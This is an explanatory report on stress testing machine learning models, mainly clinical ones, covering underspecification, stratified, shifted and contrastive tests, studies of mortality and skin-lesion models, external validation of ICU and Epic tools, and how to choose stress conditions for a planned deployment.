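# Stress testing machine learning models: finding and simulating the conditions under which they become unreliable

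## What stress testing is and what an average score hides

Stress testing in machine learning means deliberately evaluating a trained model under conditions in which it is likely to do badly. The usual evaluation instead scores the model on a random sample of cases similar to its training data. The term comes from engineering, where people load a part or structure beyond its normal working range to see where it breaks. Many of the examples come from medicine, because a clinical model is eventually used with patients, scanners and hospital routines that its training data did not contain, and its mistakes can harm people.

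A machine learning model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph of a mole, and returns an answer, such as "melanoma" or "benign". Developers collect examples with known answers, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the function until its answers mostly match the known ones. Before training, the developers set aside some examples at random, and afterwards they score the model on these to check that it has done more than memorise. The set-aside examples are called the in-distribution test set because they come from the same source as the training data. The error rate is the share of them that the model gets wrong.

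That error rate is a fair estimate of how the model will do on future cases if they come from the same source in the same proportions. Often they do not, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner or a clinic with older patients adopts the model. Any such difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on is called a distribution shift.

### How an average hides a failure

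Suppose a test set holds 1,000 patients. The hospital's main scanner imaged 950 of them, and the model errs on 2% of these, or 19 patients. An older machine imaged the other 50, and the model errs on 40% of these, or 20 patients. The overall error rate is 39 in 1,000, or 3.9%, which looks respectable but hides that the older machine accounts for 5% of the patients and more than half of the mistakes.

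The overall error rate is a weighted average, 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%, which hides the 40% error rate on the older machine because that machine has a weight of only 0.05. If the developers cut the error rate on the main scanner from 2% to 1%, the overall rate falls to 2.95%. They can then report about a quarter fewer errors, although the rate for patients on the older machine is still 40%. If a second clinic adopts the original model and half of its patients go through the older machine, the overall error rate there is 21%, even though the model and its error rate on each machine are the same.

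Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, make the same objection to the average and add that it counts every error as equally bad. Mistaking a person for an animal lowers a vision system's score no more than mistaking a cat for a dog. In a clinic, a missed melanoma and an unnecessary biopsy would each count as one error. They point out that a system with 99% accuracy may have severe faults in the remaining 1%.

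Splitting the score by scanner would have exposed the problem in this example, because the test set included scans from the older machine. Such problems are harder to find when the test set has no examples of the condition that matters. Two models can then have the same score overall and in every group anyone checked, but still behave differently in use.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) give the standard account of that problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score similarly on the in-distribution test set but behave differently on other data.

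In their notation, P is the distribution that supplies the training data, and the risk of a model f is its expected loss on cases from P, written R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where ℓ measures how far the answer f(X) is from the true answer Y. The procedure searches a large set of possible models, F, for one with low risk. A smaller set within F, called F*, contains models with nearly the same low risk. Some may rely on the shape of a lesion and others on the lighting. If risk on P is the only criterion, it gives no basis for choosing between them, and trivial details such as the random numbers at the start of training determine which one the procedure returns. F* may well contain a model that would work in the new hospital, but the criterion does not favour it over the others.

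The clearest of their examples is an epidemic forecast with only two unknown numbers. The SIR model divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (R), and describes how each number changes over time:

dS/dt = −β(I/N)S

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Here β is the transmission rate and D is the average time a person stays infectious. A forecaster must work out both from the infection counts for the first few weeks. In those weeks almost everyone is still susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the early data determine only that difference.

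Infections grow at 0.1 per day for a disease with β = 1.1 and D = 1 day, and also for one with β = 0.15 and D = 20 days, so their early curves are practically the same. But the SIR equations imply that, when nearly everyone starts out susceptible, the largest share of the population infected at one time is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD). This peak is about 0.4% for the short illness, where βD is 1.1, and about 30% for the long one, where βD is 3. In a city of a million people, roughly 4,300 would be infected at once at the peak of the short illness and 300,000 at the peak of the long one.

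D'Amour and colleagues ran this experiment on data simulated from the SIR equations themselves, so a wrong theory of epidemics could not explain the results. They fitted β and D by gradient descent, which starts from a guess and improves it in small steps. Two fitted models matched the observed infections identically but forecast peaks orders of magnitude apart. Changing only the initial guess for D changed the forecast. More counts from the same early weeks would hardly help, since they would measure the same difference between β and 1/D again. Outside knowledge does help, because studies of how long patients carry the virus narrow down D and surveys of how people mix narrow down β.

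A modern neural network has millions of adjustable numbers instead of two, which leaves far more room for the same ambiguity. Researchers cannot write down F* for such a network, but they can sample it by training the network several times with different random seeds, confirming that the copies score alike on the in-distribution test set, and then comparing them under stress. The group did this with 50 copies of an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. On ordinary test photographs the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs the average fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict which copies would be most accurate under stress. Medical models showed similar divergence, and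 Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, warn that significance tests comparing imaging models usually don't account for it.

A stress test result applies only to the trained copy that was tested. It does not carry over to the architecture in general, or to next month's retrained version of the same product.

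Underspecification is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model has memorised the noise in its training examples. Pacholec, Flatland and colleagues (2025) explain in *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* that ordinary held-out cases reveal overfitting, because the model does badly on them. But an underspecified procedure can produce models that all do well on held-out cases.

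Some faults also raise a model's score on an in-distribution test. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around moles they thought cancerous. The ink really did predict cancer in those data, so a model had to use it to get the best possible score, and every retrained copy would have had the same fault. Fixing this fault means changing the data. When the problem is underspecification, retrained copies differ from one another, and D'Amour and colleagues argue that developers can add a requirement, or pick a better copy, without losing ordinary accuracy. A stress test can expose either fault, but developers have to compare several copies to know which one they have found.

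### Three types of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues define a stress test as an evaluation that could prove a particular statement about a model false. They take from earlier work the idea of a contract, an explicit statement of how a model should behave. The in-distribution test checks only the contract about average performance on future cases from P. A stress test checks a different one, for instance that a diagnosis should not depend on the make of camera. Failing the test shows that the statement is false, while passing means only that one attempt to refute it did not succeed. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (2025) makes a closely related proposal for large medical models, which is to decide in advance which kinds of robustness matter for the task and design the tests from that specification.

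The simplest design is the stratified test, which needs no new data. The tester picks a recorded attribute A, divides the test set D′ into one part for each value a of that attribute, D′ₐ = {(xᵢ, yᵢ) : Aᵢ = a}, and compares the scores. The model should perform similarly on every part. D'Amour and colleagues divided the test images of a skin-condition classifier by the patient's skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to grade how skin reacts to sun. Splitting scores by scanner, as in the example above, is also a stratified test. Such a test works only if somebody has recorded the attribute and each part is large enough to measure. In the skin-condition test set, one skin type had only 109 of roughly four thousand images, too few for a reliable score.

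A shifted test replaces the test distribution P with a new distribution P′ that differs from it in a specific way. The tester draws the test cases from P′ and computes the average score again. One way to obtain P′ is to apply a transformation T, such as blurring an image, to every input and keep the answer, so that each pair (x, y) becomes (T(x), y). Another is to gather real cases under different circumstances. For a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, D'Amour and colleagues used images from a type of camera not used for the training images. Blurring images is much easier than collecting them from a new camera, but it may be a poor substitute. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, note that simple changes of brightness or rotation resemble the variations that developers already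 use in training, so a test built on them can overestimate robustness.

Both of these designs produce averages, which can hide changes that cancel out. If rotating 1,000 images turns 30 right answers into wrong ones and 30 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy stays the same even though 60 patients have received a different diagnosis. A contrastive test detects these changes because it compares the model's answers case by case. The tester transforms each input xᵢ in several ways to make a matched set zᵢ = (T₁(xᵢ), T₂(xᵢ), …), then measures how much the model's answers vary within the set. If the transformations don't change the true answer, any disagreement means that at least one answer is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know which.

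Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, stress tested classifiers that matched dermatologists at telling melanomas from harmless moles. They rotated and flipped the photographs and altered brightness and contrast. These changes don't affect the correct diagnosis, but they produced wrong calls for between 6.5% and 22% of lesions, depending on the test set. The researchers also compared unaltered photographs that clinic staff had taken of the same lesion in the same setting. In one set, the model's answers disagreed for 24 of 79 lesions.

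The same altered data can be used for both a shifted and a contrastive test. D'Amour and colleagues tested a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records by moving the recorded times of day by a fixed amount. They reasoned that the model's predictions should depend more on a patient's physiology than on the ward's timetable. They ran a shifted test by scoring the model on all the altered records, and a contrastive test by comparing its prediction for each patient before and after the change. The contrastive test showed which decisions had flipped.

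### What the term covers

Software developers used the phrase "stress testing" before machine learning researchers did, and they mean something else by it. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level Specialist Syllabus Performance Testing* (2018), from an international body that certifies software testers, defines load testing as checking how a system copes with rising but realistic levels of use. It defines stress testing as applying peak loads at or beyond the system's limits, or reducing the available memory, bandwidth or computing capacity. A diagnostic service could pass every such test and still misdiagnose everyone photographed with the older camera. Rostamzadeh and colleagues nonetheless want machine learning developers to copy software testers' habit of deliberately writing down awkward cases and checking each one.

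External validation is much closer to stress testing, and the two differ partly in purpose. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, define external validation as validation on new patients from another place or time. Researchers usually take the new hospital's patients as they come and report how well the model performs on them, which is valuable but gives another average over another mix of patients. A stress tester starts from a suspected weakness and selects cases to test it. External validation is also a stress test when someone chooses the second hospital because it has a different scanner. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) argues that good performance at one new site cannot show that a model will work everywhere, and recommends testing in many places and over time.

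In an adversarial attack, someone searches for a change to the input, often too small for a person to see, that makes the model answer wrongly. Pacholec and colleagues separate resistance to such attacks from natural robustness, which concerns the corruptions and differences that arise on their own when equipment or surroundings change. This report uses "stress testing" mainly for tests of natural robustness. A model can stay accurate on dusty or poorly lit images and still fail on a pattern of pixels computed to cause an error, which no clinic would produce by accident.

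Authors and regulators define stress testing differently. Pacholec and colleagues say there is no consensus on which processes it includes, and they list it as one component of external validation. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (2026), China's medical-device regulator, the NMPA, reserves the term for tests on rare or special real samples and classes tests on perturbed or artificially generated samples as adversarial testing. By that definition, testing a model on a rotated photograph of a mole is not stress testing. *Fluoroscopy-Guided Motion Management in Particle Therapy* (2026), a review of X-ray tracking during radiotherapy, proposes a broader stress-test protocol that includes geometric changes, poor image quality, adversarial attacks and checks on the explanations that accompany a model's predictions.

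Stress testing is older than the term. Rostamzadeh and colleagues note that in 1986 Guida and Mauri proposed testing language systems with both a random sample and many rewordings of the same sentence, which would now count as a contrastive test. They blame the success of statistical methods in the 1990s for the later narrowing of evaluation to held-out test sets. By 2018 researchers in language processing were using "stress test" for sentence pairs with spelling errors or meaningless additions, and in 2021 Young and colleagues applied "computational stress tests" to skin images.

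The term has since gained a narrower use, for methods that search for difficult conditions automatically. *GASTeN* (Cunha, Soares and colleagues, 2023) trains a generator to produce realistic images that a given classifier labels with low confidence. In *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models*, Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2024) credit that work with pioneering stress testing in computer vision. The credit is fair for this narrower use, though the work on skin and retinal images came earlier. Inácio and colleagues say that a model is under stress when it behaves badly, for example by making larger errors than usual or becoming less certain, and they describe stress testing as identifying, modelling or simulating challenging scenarios. Identifying a scenario means finding it among existing cases, modelling it means learning which properties of a case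 go with large errors so that those errors can be predicted, and simulating it means creating cases that the data lack.

D'Amour and colleagues work in the opposite order. They begin with an expectation and look for cases that would refute it, so their method can only check expectations that somebody thought to write down. Cunha, Inácio and their co-authors begin with the model's errors or uncertain predictions and work back to the conditions that produce them, which can reveal a weakness nobody suspected. Their approach can also produce images too ambiguous for any expectation about them to be reasonable. Some of the images that Cunha and colleagues generated confused people too.

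## Clinical models that passed ordinary validation and still failed

Hospitals use models to warn staff that a patient is getting worse. Such a model should raise its estimate of risk when a patient's breathing slows to a dangerous rate. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025), Pias, Afrose and colleagues checked whether common clinical models do this, and most of those they tested did not respond adequately to critically ill patients.

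### Patients the models failed to flag

The study covered two kinds of prediction, with two datasets for each. The first was whether a patient would die in hospital, based on 48 hours of intensive care records. The researchers trained models for this on MIMIC-III, a public collection of American intensive care data with 21,139 records, and separately on eICU, a similar collection with 30,681. The second was whether a cancer patient would live another five years. Models for this used 248,751 breast cancer cases and 205,555 lung cancer cases from SEER, a registry programme of the US National Cancer Institute.

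In MIMIC-III 13.2% of the patients died, and the random test set held 15% of the records. That leaves roughly 420 deaths to represent every way an intensive care patient can decline. The researchers therefore generated 177,507 test patients from a handful of real survivors with healthy readings, called seeds. To create a patient with dangerously slow breathing, they replaced a seed's 48 hourly breathing rates with values scattered around an abnormally low rate and left the other readings unchanged. They repeated this across the whole range of breathing rates in the data, did the same for other vital signs, and also changed up to six signs together. They took the critical ranges from medical literature and labelled patients who stayed in those ranges as deaths.

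They made another 12 patients by gradient ascent, which doesn't require anyone to choose the abnormal values in advance. It works as follows:

1. Take the record x of a healthy survivor and a trained model f, whose internal numbers stay fixed throughout.
2. Compute the model's loss on that record. For a survivor the usual loss is −ln(1 − f(x)), where f(x) is the predicted risk of death, so the loss grows as the predicted risk rises.
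3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the readings, ∇ₓℓ. It gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when each hourly reading changes slightly.
4. Move the readings a small step in that direction, x ← x + η∇ₓℓ. The step size η ranged from 0.001 to 0.2, depending on the vital sign. To study one vital sign, change only its readings.
5. Repeat. The record moves gradually towards the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the model switches from "will survive" to "will die".

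The resulting patients got worse over the 48 hours, for example through falling blood pressure or body temperature. Two doctors reviewed all 12 and agreed that a model should rate them as high risk.

The most complete results are for three mortality models trained on MIMIC-III. Logistic regression adds up weighted summaries of the vital signs and converts the total into a probability. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a neural network that processes the 48 hours of data in order and carries information forward. A channel-wise LSTM processes each vital sign separately before combining them. The table shows the share of generated patients whom each model correctly rated as high risk.

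| Generated patients | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign in a critical range | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several vital signs in a critical range | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| Deteriorating over 48 hours | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The three models were right in 16 of 36 attempts (44%) on the deteriorating patients. Overall, the mortality models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries in the generated cases, according to the study.

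The LSTM's result of 8 out of 12 overstates how well it performs, because the researchers used its own gradients to make these patients, changing each record in whatever direction raised the LSTM's predicted risk. Its average scores on the patients it caught were only 0.22 or 0.23, and the alert threshold was 0.22. Gradient ascent can also fail to reveal that a model ignores a vital sign, because the gradient for that sign is close to zero and the procedure hardly changes it. Varying each vital sign across its full range, as the researchers did for most of their test patients, can expose that fault.

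The Glasgow Coma Scale grades consciousness from 3 to 15, and lower scores mean worse injuries. The channel-wise LSTM gave near-zero risk to 15 combinations of eye, speech and movement scores that count as severe injuries. It gave a patient with a total of 10 a risk of 0.01 and a less impaired patient with a total of 12 a risk of 0.58. Logistic regression did well on this scale but had trouble with vital signs, because its predicted risk can only rise or only fall as a reading increases, whereas very low and very high temperatures are both dangerous. With six vital signs all in their high critical ranges, logistic regression rated every patient as safer than the healthy seed.

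To see where the LSTM lost the information, the researchers drew neural activation maps. They varied one vital sign at a time, recorded the output (from 0 to 1) of each of the 16 units in an internal layer, and compared the average output in the normal and critical ranges. The averages differed by only 0.01 to 0.04 for most vital signs, but by 0.14 to 0.16 for low temperature and fast breathing. Most units barely reacted to glucose or diastolic blood pressure, so lowering the alert threshold would not have restored the missing response.

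Giving the rarer outcome more weight in training, or generating extra training examples of it, helped little and sometimes made results worse. A transformer, a newer kind of network, responded to more of the abnormal readings but still missed very slow breathing and high temperatures. The main breast cancer model gave no alerts at any tumour size when only tumour size changed, but it caught at least 90% of cases in which tumour size, lymph nodes and cancer grade were all at their worst.

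The percentages depend on disputable labels. Doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 generated intensive care patients, and the researchers labelled the rest by rule. Real patients with critical readings often survive, especially under treatment, so a score below the threshold isn't always a mistake. Nearly all the generated patients were derived from five seeds, and a patient who breathes far too slowly for two days while every other reading stays ideal may never appear on a ward. Pias and colleagues acknowledge that their test patients differ greatly from the training data, but argue that the failures are unacceptable because such conditions could occur in practice. The flat response curves are stronger evidence than the percentages because they don't rely on the labels. If predicted risk hardly changes while glucose goes from normal to life-threatening, the model barely uses glucose for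 that patient.

### Why a robust model can ignore a decline

Developers usually want a model's answer to stay the same when its input changes slightly, because measurements are noisy. One common way to express this is the Lipschitz condition,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two inputs and L is a constant. The smaller L is, the less the output can change. Pias and colleagues warn that optimising a clinical model for this property may make it even less sensitive to changes in a patient's condition. They call the ability to react to such changes responsiveness.

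Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 0.02 and the hospital sends an alert when it reaches 0.22. The patient's blood pressure then stays two standard deviations below its earlier level for all 48 hourly readings. This changes the record by a Euclidean distance of 2 × √48, or about 13.9. If L is 0.01, the predicted risk can rise by at most 0.139, to about 0.16, which is too low to trigger an alert no matter how dangerous the fall in blood pressure is.

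Random measurement errors of two standard deviations, some up and some down, would move the record exactly as far as a sustained fall of the same size. The Lipschitz condition depends only on distance, so it limits the model's response to both equally. A tester therefore needs one set of changes that should not affect the prediction and another that should move it in a known direction. The second set is necessary because a model that always predicts a risk of 0.02 would pass every test in the first.

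Pias and colleagues make this argument in their discussion but did not train models with different values of L to measure the effect. The mathematical limit still holds, though how much responsiveness a real model loses depends on how strictly its developers enforce the condition.

### Equally accurate copies that fail on different patients

D'Amour and colleagues examined whether another version of the same model would have avoided such a failure. They used genetic models, which are simple enough to vary deliberately. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so researchers often can't tell from the data which of them affects the trait. They commonly group these variants and keep one to represent each group.

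The team used data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, to build 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of representatives. The scores performed comparably on held-out British participants, but their performance varied far more on participants whom the researchers classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.070 to 0.20), where 1 would mean that the scores came in the same order in both groups and 0 would mean no relationship between the orders. Picking the best score on British participants was therefore almost useless for finding one that worked well on the others. A standard method for choosing representatives performed slightly better in the British group but had no advantage in the other.

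Genetic variants that occur together in one population may not do so in another. When they don't, a score built on a variant that only accompanies the causal one loses accuracy, unlike a score built on the causal variant itself.

The same group trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The copies' AUCs varied more on 287 images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on 3,712 ordinary test images. Smaller test sets produce more variation, but the difference remained in a statistical test that accounted for size (p = 0.007). Two copies gave almost equally reliable risk estimates on the four familiar camera types, but one was clearly less reliable than the other on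 the new type.

The evidence from skin images is weaker. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. To check whether small samples explained this, the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels many times and measured the variation that arose by chance. Chance could easily account for the variation in three of the four types examined. The exception was type IV, with 798 images (p = 0.03), but one such result among four is suggestive at most, and the researchers call it exploratory.

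The kidney-injury model predicts injury up to 48 hours ahead and used hospital records from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions, with five random seeds for each of three network designs. They scored each version by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of alerts that are correct as the model catches more of the cases. On ordinary test data, the versions scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a scale adjusted for how common the injury is.

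The group then changed the recorded times of day, and in a second test also removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. Scores fell and varied more between versions of the model, most of all when the researchers made both changes. Some loss was reasonable, because kidney function varies over the day and the removed tests contained real information about the patients. The disagreement between versions is harder to justify. In two networks that differed only in their random seed, the decisions that flipped were mostly for different patients or different moments. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without any record of the time did just as well on ordinary test data, so the model did not need to rely on the time of day.

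### Skin-lesion classifiers in 2021

In an early example from dermatology, Young and colleagues found that their classifiers' predictions changed across rotated and repeated photographs, and that their confidence scores were also unreliable. Doctors may rely more on a model when its confidence is high, so predictions made with 90% confidence should be right about 90% of the time. The researchers corrected the scores with a standard method and tested the classifiers on photographs that a veterans' hospital had taken for remote diagnosis. They expected 90.7% accuracy based on their validation data, but observed 77.2%.

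They also tested the main classifier on two conditions missing from its training data, which contained only melanomas and ordinary moles. These were actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage, and seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The classifier was about as confident in calling them melanoma as it was on real melanomas. A training method that let it decline difficult cases did not help.

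The failure on rotated photographs was surprising because the developers had included rotated images in training. Young and colleagues suggest that training covers only some of the infinitely many ways to alter an image. Averaging the predictions for several altered copies of each photograph did not improve the AUC. The classifiers were research models, and the patients were mostly older and white, so the exact error rates may not apply to a commercial product or a more varied clinic.

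### Accuracy at new hospitals

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 of them (14.7%) tested a model on patients from a hospital that had supplied no training data. On these new patients, the AUC fell by 0.037 on average. It fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases, and the largest fall was 0.391. It rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5% of cases, which suggests that the new patients were easier to classify.

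A small fall in AUC, such as the average of 0.037, can accompany a much larger loss on other measures. Rockenschaub and colleagues cite a 2019 sepsis prediction competition in which the AUC dropped only slightly at a new hospital. The organisers also used a measure that rewarded timely warnings, and by that measure the predictions were worse than making none. The average may also be too favourable because researchers who test their models at other hospitals may be the ones who designed them to work there. The evidence also comes from a narrow range of hospitals, since about 80% of the studies with an external test used some version of MIMIC, a dataset from a single American hospital.

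Reviews of particular conditions support the same conclusion. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury in the intensive care* (2025) found that a third of its studies tested models externally, and that the AUC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 in those tests. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* (2026) covered 84 studies with 235 models, but only 11 of the studies developed a model and validated it both internally and externally.

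Commercial models allow a more direct comparison because the vendor publishes an expected performance figure. Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, sells hospitals a set of prediction tools. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled independent tests of these tools.

| Epic's tool | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC in independent studies |
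|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration tool performed about as well as claimed, so moving a model to new hospitals doesn't always reduce its accuracy. The choice of patients may explain part of the gap for the end-of-life tool. Two of its three studies included only people with cancer, who are more alike than people in a general population and harder to rank. The third study, of older adults in general, found an AUC of 0.82. The sepsis tool's results varied widely around the pooled figure. In a study of nine hospitals, its AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72.

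Epic has since replaced the sepsis model and lets each hospital adjust the new version using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. It did better than the old version at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84.

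The sites still needed very different settings. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one had to send an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied its threshold from another site could miss many more patients than it intended, and the AUC would not reveal this, because it measures only how well a model ranks patients. At the 60% setting, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. Wong and colleagues also followed the developer's advice to disregard scores from the first hour for patients without a blood count. This excluded between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, so the results don't cover patients who already had sepsis soon after arrival.

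### What is particular to medicine

Several features of medicine make such failures likely and hard to detect. One is that the most dangerous conditions are often rare in the data. The SEER breast cancer data contain 81,749 cases of grade 3 cancer and only 3,002 of grade 4, the most aggressive. Pias and colleagues think this imbalance may explain why their model sent slightly fewer alerts for grade 4 than for grade 3 when they altered the records of patients who had died.

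Reliable labels are also scarce. A hospital can't create a thousand patients and observe their outcomes, and doctors have little time to label synthetic cases. Even the diagnosis can be uncertain. Wong and colleagues had to infer sepsis from a combination of antibiotic orders, laboratory cultures and signs of organ failure, so some of a model's apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

Medical records also reflect staff habits, which change. Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotic prescriptions as an input, but a doctor who prescribes antibiotics may already suspect an infection. A model that relies on these prescriptions can score well in validation but give doctors little new information, or lose accuracy when prescribing rules change.

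Some errors also do more harm than others. A missed case of sepsis can kill, while a false alert takes a few minutes to check and makes staff somewhat less willing to respond to the next one. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the 60% setting produced about three to seven false alarms for every correct one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many staff are available to check the alarms.

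Much of this applies to lending and fraud detection. Fraud is rare, a missed fraud usually costs more than a needless check, and a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The responsiveness test needs almost no change. A tester can add missed payments to a real applicant's good record, keep everything else the same, and check that the predicted risk of default goes up. Doctors have published ranges for a safe pulse or temperature, but lenders have no equally firm standard for a safe level of debt, so they have to justify more of their expectations from their own records. Fraud detection is also difficult because criminals study which transactions get through and change their methods.

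## Choosing the conditions to test and what counts as failure

The researchers who tested hospital mortality models could look up which vital sign values are dangerous and test those directly. Usually, though, a tester starts with only a general description of how a hospital or company plans to use a model. To turn that description into a useful test, the tester has to choose the stress conditions, decide how bad a result must be to count as a failure, and collect enough cases to tell a failure from bad luck.

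### From a planned use to a list of conditions

The tester first writes down the planned use in detail: who the patients are, who collects the data and with what equipment, and what staff will do with the model's answer. The tester then compares each detail with how the developers obtained their training data, and every difference is a possible stress condition.

Suppose a model detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Trained hospital staff took the photographs used to develop it with a large fixed camera, after giving patients drops to widen their pupils. A pharmacy chain now wants to use the model for adults with diabetes. Pharmacy assistants will take the photographs with a handheld camera and without drops. For each customer, the model will output either a referral to an eye specialist or a recommendation for another photograph in a year.

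The camera and the missing drops are obvious differences, but a checklist helps to find others. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) found eight types of robustness examined in 274 publications: robustness to altered inputs, missing data, wrong labels, imbalanced data, the choice of input features, the choice of model and training method, new settings, and adversarial attacks. Its examples help to find stress conditions from each of the main sources.

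Patients may differ from those in the training data in age, sex, ethnicity or the severity of their disease. Some of the reviewed work compared planned admissions with emergencies, and some checked whether a model still worked in patients who also had other illnesses. Other illnesses are easy to overlook if the developers trained the model on patients with only one disease.

Equipment includes settings as well as machines. For CT scans, the review lists the scanner model, the radiation dose and the method of reconstructing the image. Software that crops or compresses an image before it reaches the model can also cause errors. Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend testing the model together with the other components of the system, because errors from different components can compound in ways that separate tests do not reveal.

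Clinical practice can change while the patients and machines stay the same. Balendran and colleagues mention models whose training labels were recorded treatment decisions instead of diagnoses. Such a model learns what doctors prescribed when the data were recorded, so a new treatment guideline can suddenly make its answers out of date.

Data can be missing at random, missing for a reason, or missing for every patient because a clinic never takes a certain measurement. Random gaps are the easiest to simulate, but a blood test is often missing because a doctor saw no need for it. Deleting results at random does not reproduce that pattern. Wrong values need separate tests. A blood glucose of 5.5 is normal in millimoles per litre, but a system that expects milligrams per decilitre would treat it as dangerously low.

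For the pharmacies, the list might begin like this:

| Stress condition | Where to get cases | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Older customers with cataracts, which cloud the photograph | Existing patient records | Catch as much disease as in other customers, or reject the photograph as unreadable |
| Handheld camera | Photograph the same people with both cameras | Give the same answer |
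| No eye drops | Photograph the same people before and after drops | Give the same answer, or reject the photograph as too dark |
| One eye missing, or the same eye uploaded twice | Delete or duplicate photographs | Request the missing photograph |
| Advanced disease that threatens sight | Eye hospitals | Refer almost everyone |
| A different serious problem, such as a detached retina | Eye hospitals | Avoid giving an all-clear |

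Some items in the review concern training, such as which features the developers select. A tester cannot examine these choices by changing a finished model's inputs, but can ask the developers for several retrained copies and run the same tests on each. Wrong labels matter in the test set as well as in training, as with the uncertain diagnoses of sepsis.

The amount of research on a condition is a poor guide to its importance. The reviewers counted 526 combinations of medical field, data type, model type and robustness type. Of these, 27% involved altered inputs, such as noisy or blurred images, and only 3% involved imbalanced data, in which one outcome is rare. Altered inputs may be studied more partly because adding noise to an image takes one line of code. Missing data came up in about 20% of the combinations that used clinical data, although hospital records almost always have gaps.

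Developers can also find conditions to test by asking the people involved. Balendran and colleagues note that patients mostly encounter problems with data collection, while clinicians and operators see what happens when a model moves to a new setting. For example, a pharmacy assistant will probably know long before the developers that the lens picks up fingerprints.

### Rare cases with severe consequences

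A tester who includes only likely conditions may leave out the most harmful ones. Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that testing on a new distribution does not solve this, because the result is still an average. They want developers to write separate tests for corner cases, which are unusual situations at the edge of what a system will encounter, and to rank these cases by how severe a failure would be. For a self-driving car, misidentifying a pedestrian is much more serious than misidentifying a can on the street. Severity also depends on the surroundings, since missing a stop sign is more dangerous when people are crossing.

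Suppose 1,500 of 10,000 pharmacy customers have blurred photographs and 50 have advanced eye disease. If the model wrongly refers 10% of the first group, 150 people make an unnecessary visit to a specialist. If it misses 10% of the second group, five people may lose their sight. A team that considers one such miss as bad as 100 unnecessary visits would count the five misses as equal to 500 visits, more than three times the 150 caused by blur. The weight of 100 is a value judgement, and the team should record it so that others can challenge it.

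This approach has no natural stopping point, because someone can always think of a rarer and worse corner case. A tester who chooses conditions by likelihood can stop after covering, say, 99% of expected patients. Conditions can also occur together, so ten that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. Rostamzadeh and colleagues do not offer a rule for when to stop.

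Drug safety has the same problem. Balendran and colleagues cite thalidomide, which doctors prescribed widely before anyone discovered that it harmed babies in the womb. The scandal led to permanent monitoring of approved drugs, and some researchers now want similar monitoring for medical algorithms.

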